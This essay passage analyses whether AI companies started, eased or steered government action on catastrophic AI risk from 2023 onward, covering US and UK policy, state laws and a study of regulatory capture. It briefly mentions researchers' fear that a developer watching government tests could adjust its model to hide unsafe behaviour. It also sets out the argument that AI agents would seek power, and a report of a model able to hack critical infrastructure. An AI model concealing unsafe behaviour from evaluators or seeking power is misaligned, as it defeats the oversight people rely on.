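|---|---|---|
| March 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | OpenAI built the model |
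| March 22 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful models | A nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published it; Musk signed, and Altman later rejected the pause |
| May 4 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets AI executives at the White House | The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came by invitation |
| May 24 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets AI executives in London | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed to work with his government |
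| May 30 | A one-sentence statement compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war | A nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published it; the same three executives signed, as did many academics |
| July 21 | The White House announces voluntary commitments | Seven companies made the promises |
| October 30 | Biden signs his executive order on AI | The order built on the July promises |
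| November 1–2 | Britain hosts the Bletchley Park summit | Companies attended and agreed to give governments early access to models |

### Whether the companies started it

A few US officials were acting on advanced AI before ChatGPT existed. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, recalls being convinced in 2020 by OpenAI's GPT-3 and a paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves as developers use more computing power. He and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 preparing limits on chip exports to China, which took effect the month before ChatGPT's release.

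The industry had a part in this, since Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic worked on the scaling paper. But published research and a working model persuaded Buchanan, who doesn't mention lobbying. The chip controls are also only indirect evidence of concern about catastrophe, because officials justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons design and code-breaking.

Most of the White House noticed AI later. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, said in Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools* that some national security staff had worried about AI ahead of time but "most of us didn't see it coming." In March 2023, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. According to a *WIRED* article that Ben's Bites reproduced, the executive order came about because ChatGPT "had stunned the world."

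The officials who explained Biden's reaction talked mostly about deception. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. The only catastrophe in Reed's account comes from a *Mission: Impossible* film Biden watched at Camp David, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about."

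Reed had reasons to tell the story this way, since he was promoting the order and an aide would rather say the president was curious than that he was lobbied. Biden also questioned technology executives at several meetings, so they had chances to influence him. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone from the industry had to persuade him that AI was dangerous. The accounts also don't explain the order's rules on the largest models, which probably owed more to the security staff than to Biden's reaction to pictures of his dog.

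The best evidence that the companies' warnings mattered comes from Britain. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on October 26, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" warned of such risks. He had made a similar argument in June, telling a technology conference that the "very pioneers of AI" were warning about extreme risks.

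This was a public justification, and a politician who wants to be believed about an unfamiliar danger will naturally cite the people building the technology. Sunak had other grounds too, including a UK Government paper on the risks of frontier AI, published on the day of the speech, that drew on intelligence assessments. He also had a diplomatic ambition. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, quotes him as wanting Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation."

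TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the May 24 meeting in Downing Street. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised Altman, Amodei and Hassabis by turning to the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If this account is right, the prime minister raised the risks, but he was responding to a declaration the executives had signed.

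The dates don't quite fit, because the Center for AI Safety published the declaration six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed earlier and Sunak may have heard about it, or *TIME*'s two sources may have confused separate conversations. Either way, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement released on the day of the meeting, listed "existential threats" among the topics discussed.

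### How the companies made it easier

In the Sidecar interview, Reed said the most important parts of Biden's order were voluntary commitments that the companies were "eager to do." The White House lacked the legal authority to impose most of them. Reed added that the companies could not legally agree on common practices among themselves, so the government brought them together. If they had refused to take part, there would have been no July commitments.

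Reed somewhat understates what the government could do alone. Biden's order required leading developers to share their safety test results under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. The government did not need the developers' consent, although a hostile company could have challenged the requirement in court.

Britain depended much more on the companies' goodwill, because it had little jurisdiction over American developers. At the Downing Street meeting, Sunak got all three executives to promise access to their models before release. According to TIME, British officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model itself. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. Officials realized they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface,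 dropped the request, and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

The companies did make one concession by agreeing not to keep logs of the tests, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch them could adjust its model to hide unsafe behavior. At Bletchley, Sunak announced that developers would give governments early access to their models, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found few details. A company could have prevented the testing by withholding its models.

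Governments might have acted on AI even if the companies had opposed them. The European Union went ahead with its AI Act while OpenAI, Google and Microsoft lobbied to weaken it. But that law began as a set of rules for risky uses of AI, so it is an imperfect guide to what governments would have done about catastrophic risk.

### How the companies steered it

The July commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on sale. Biden's order similarly required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that no model at the time appears to have reached. This is close to what OpenAI had wanted, which was attention to future systems and few new duties for current ones.

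The companies also helped popularize the term "frontier". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum in July, and the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts. The term draws attention to the newest and most capable models, and can draw it away from older software, such as programs that already help employers decide whom to hire.

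Both governments had reasons of their own to prefer voluntary measures. Sunak called it "a point of principle" not to rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. His government had published its light-touch plan in March, before he met the three executives. In Washington, Biden could not create a licensing system by executive order. OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly asked for one, so both governments regulated them less than they had requested. The companies may have been happy with that result, but they did not need to bring it about.

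Sunak also said that governments should not rely on developers "marking their own homework," and he announced a public AI Safety Institute to test their models.

Other groups influenced the American order. Labor and civil rights organizations pressed the White House to deal with present harms, and Boak and O'Brien report that Biden told civil society advocates in San Francisco in June to take as long as they needed. The final order covered dangerous models, but also privacy, civil rights, workers and the labeling of AI-generated content. Sunak's speech was easier to criticize for neglecting the other subjects, and experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* complained that he focused too much on speculative catastrophes. The companies' preferred subject therefore seems to have dominated more in London than in Washington, although Sunak may have chosen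 it himself.

### Whether the companies followed

Governments issued the invitations to the May meetings. Britain had also set up its £100 million taskforce in April, before Sunak met the three executives. "Following" probably best describes Amazon and Meta, which signed the July commitments without having campaigned for strict rules on frontier models.

Governments chose when to act in 2023, but the people who ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

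### What later events add

If governments had paid attention only because the companies supported it, that attention should have faded when the support did. It did fade in Washington, where President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. By March, OpenAI and Google were asking for voluntary tests and the preemption of state laws. But Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke the order, and Trump would probably have done so whatever OpenAI wanted. The administration and the companies' requests changed within weeks of each other, so the federal record doesn't show how much each contributed.

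Biden's last months in office are weak evidence of whether federal work on catastrophic risk depended on industry support. That work continued after OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. TIME reports that the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements that month for early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In October, Biden directed the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. The government retreated from this work only under the new president. But OpenAI had opposed a binding state law, and it still supported the voluntary testing on which the federal program relied.

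Federal attention then returned under the same president. An executive order in early June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). OpenAI published its blueprint for binding federal duties a day later, so the blueprint could not have prompted the order, although the company could have made similar arguments in private. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that by mid-September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

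A Republican administration was therefore not enough by itself to keep catastrophic risk off the agenda. But the models had become more capable at about the same time as OpenAI became more willing to accept rules, so again either change could have helped put the risk on the agenda.

The federal response took a similar form to the one in 2023. On September 29, the White House announced another executive order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) thought in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* that neither side could now plausibly deny responsibility if things went wrong. Two administrations with very different views of regulation turned to agreements with the companies, which suggests that cooperation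 is valuable to a White House that can't easily get a law through Congress.

Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the 2024 change from a Conservative to a Labour government. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had also worked on bias and the manipulation of public opinion. Severe risks stayed on the agenda more than social ones did. However, the companies kept giving the institute access to models, so the British case doesn't show what happens when they stop cooperating.

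The American states offer a better test of whether legislators needed the industry's support. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws while much of the industry was fighting state regulation. OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53, and technology lobbyists fought the Illinois audit requirement. Legislators evidently cared about catastrophic risk and acted on it without the industry's united support.

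The states that passed laws weren't facing a united industry either. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI backed the Illinois audits. New York comes closer to showing whether a state would pass a law over the industry's united opposition, but OpenAI and Anthropic publicly welcomed the version that Governor Hochul had already narrowed. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it, although the reasons he gave were mostly not theirs. The laws that states passed were narrower, and only the Illinois one requires outside audits. The companies' opposition seems to have affected how much the laws required more than whether states passed them.

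Events after 2024 can't show whether the companies were needed at the start. State legislators took up a subject that presidents, prime ministers and the press had already made respectable. If the executives had called the danger imaginary in May 2023, fewer legislators might have written such bills.

### A study of regulatory capture

In January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047, researchers interviewed AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture more broadly than most critics, who usually mean strict rules that established companies support to keep out competitors. The paper also includes lobbying that weakens rules. Under its definition, capture occurs only when industry influences policymakers and the resulting policy harms the public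 interest, so persuading officials to adopt a good rule does not count.

The researchers held 17 semi-structured interviews, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, and four with European or British policy experts. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

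| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The high count for agenda-setting supports the view that the companies steered the discussion. One interviewee thought the White House commitments and Anthropic's own safety policy had essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another said companies held workshops for policymakers to frame which risks were important. But the companies often argued that regulation itself was dangerous. Interviewees described them saying that rules would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China.

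Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said that developers had yet to make their products profitable, so protecting a market was not their aim. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy. The interviews took place before OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption, so their fear of weak rules now looks prescient.

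The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, but they don't measure how much it changed policy. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and not random. They looked only for harmful influence, so the study could not find cases in which companies improved a policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, a term they apply broadly enough to include the evasion of privacy, copyright and labor laws. The three most common accompanying justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Fear of AI was not among them, so the evidence mostly concerns an industry resisting rules rather than frightening governments into adopting them.

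### From motive to truth

Some critics argue that the companies invented or inflated the danger. One is Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford. Days before the Bletchley summit, he told *The Australian Financial Review* that the largest technology firms were spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" to bring about strict rules and escape competition, Business Insider reported. In his newsletter, quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that "overhyped risks" would let lobbyists win stifling rules.

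Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, answered that he had left Google in May to speak freely about the existential threat. He called this a "datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory." Hinton was not retaliating against Google, which he had described as a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, raised similar concerns that spring and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

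Meta's Yann LeCun sided with Ng, but in a reply to Hinton quoted by Business Insider, he said Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and protect their business. He thus accepted that the two scientists were sincere and objected to the effects of their warning, an objection that could be correct even if the danger is real. *Law Proofing the Future* similarly argues that calls to regulate AI often come from understandable concern but can still expose the public to regulatory capture when lawmakers act in haste.

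Ng's argument gives people a reason to discount what companies say. If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, because the warning helps it either way, its warning is not evidence either way. Someone who had put the chance of serious danger at 10 percent should leave it there, not lower it to zero. But if a scientist with nothing to gain is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, that warning should raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 18 percent.

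Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are weaker evidence than two fully independent warnings would be, because the two men have worked on the same problems and read the same research for decades. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, looked at much the same evidence and disagreed. Their warnings are good evidence that the companies didn't invent the concern, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because knowing how to build neural networks does not make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world.

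Self-interest is also a reason to discount the sceptics' claims, since strict rules threatened Meta's open models and Ng invests in AI start-ups. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture for this reason, citing LeCun and Andreessen among others. But self-interest does not prove a claim false, whether the claim is that AI is dangerous or that it is safe.

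Critics can dispute the existential risk from AI without discussing anyone's motives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges recent versions of one of the main arguments for that risk, which holds that AI agents with many different goals would tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. The paper cites the 2023 summit and SB 1047 as signs of unprecedented concern that needs a strong enough argument to justify it. If its criticism is right, the case for existential risk is weaker, whether or not the executives who signed the 2023 statement were sincere.

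Governments can also test some of the companies' claims. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, which a critic could have dismissed as advertising. According to CEPA, a think tank, the British institute that Sunak had founded got access to the model and within a week publicly warned that it could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. That finding confirms a serious danger from hacking but provides little evidence about the risk of human extinction, and the institute could test the model only because Anthropic let it.
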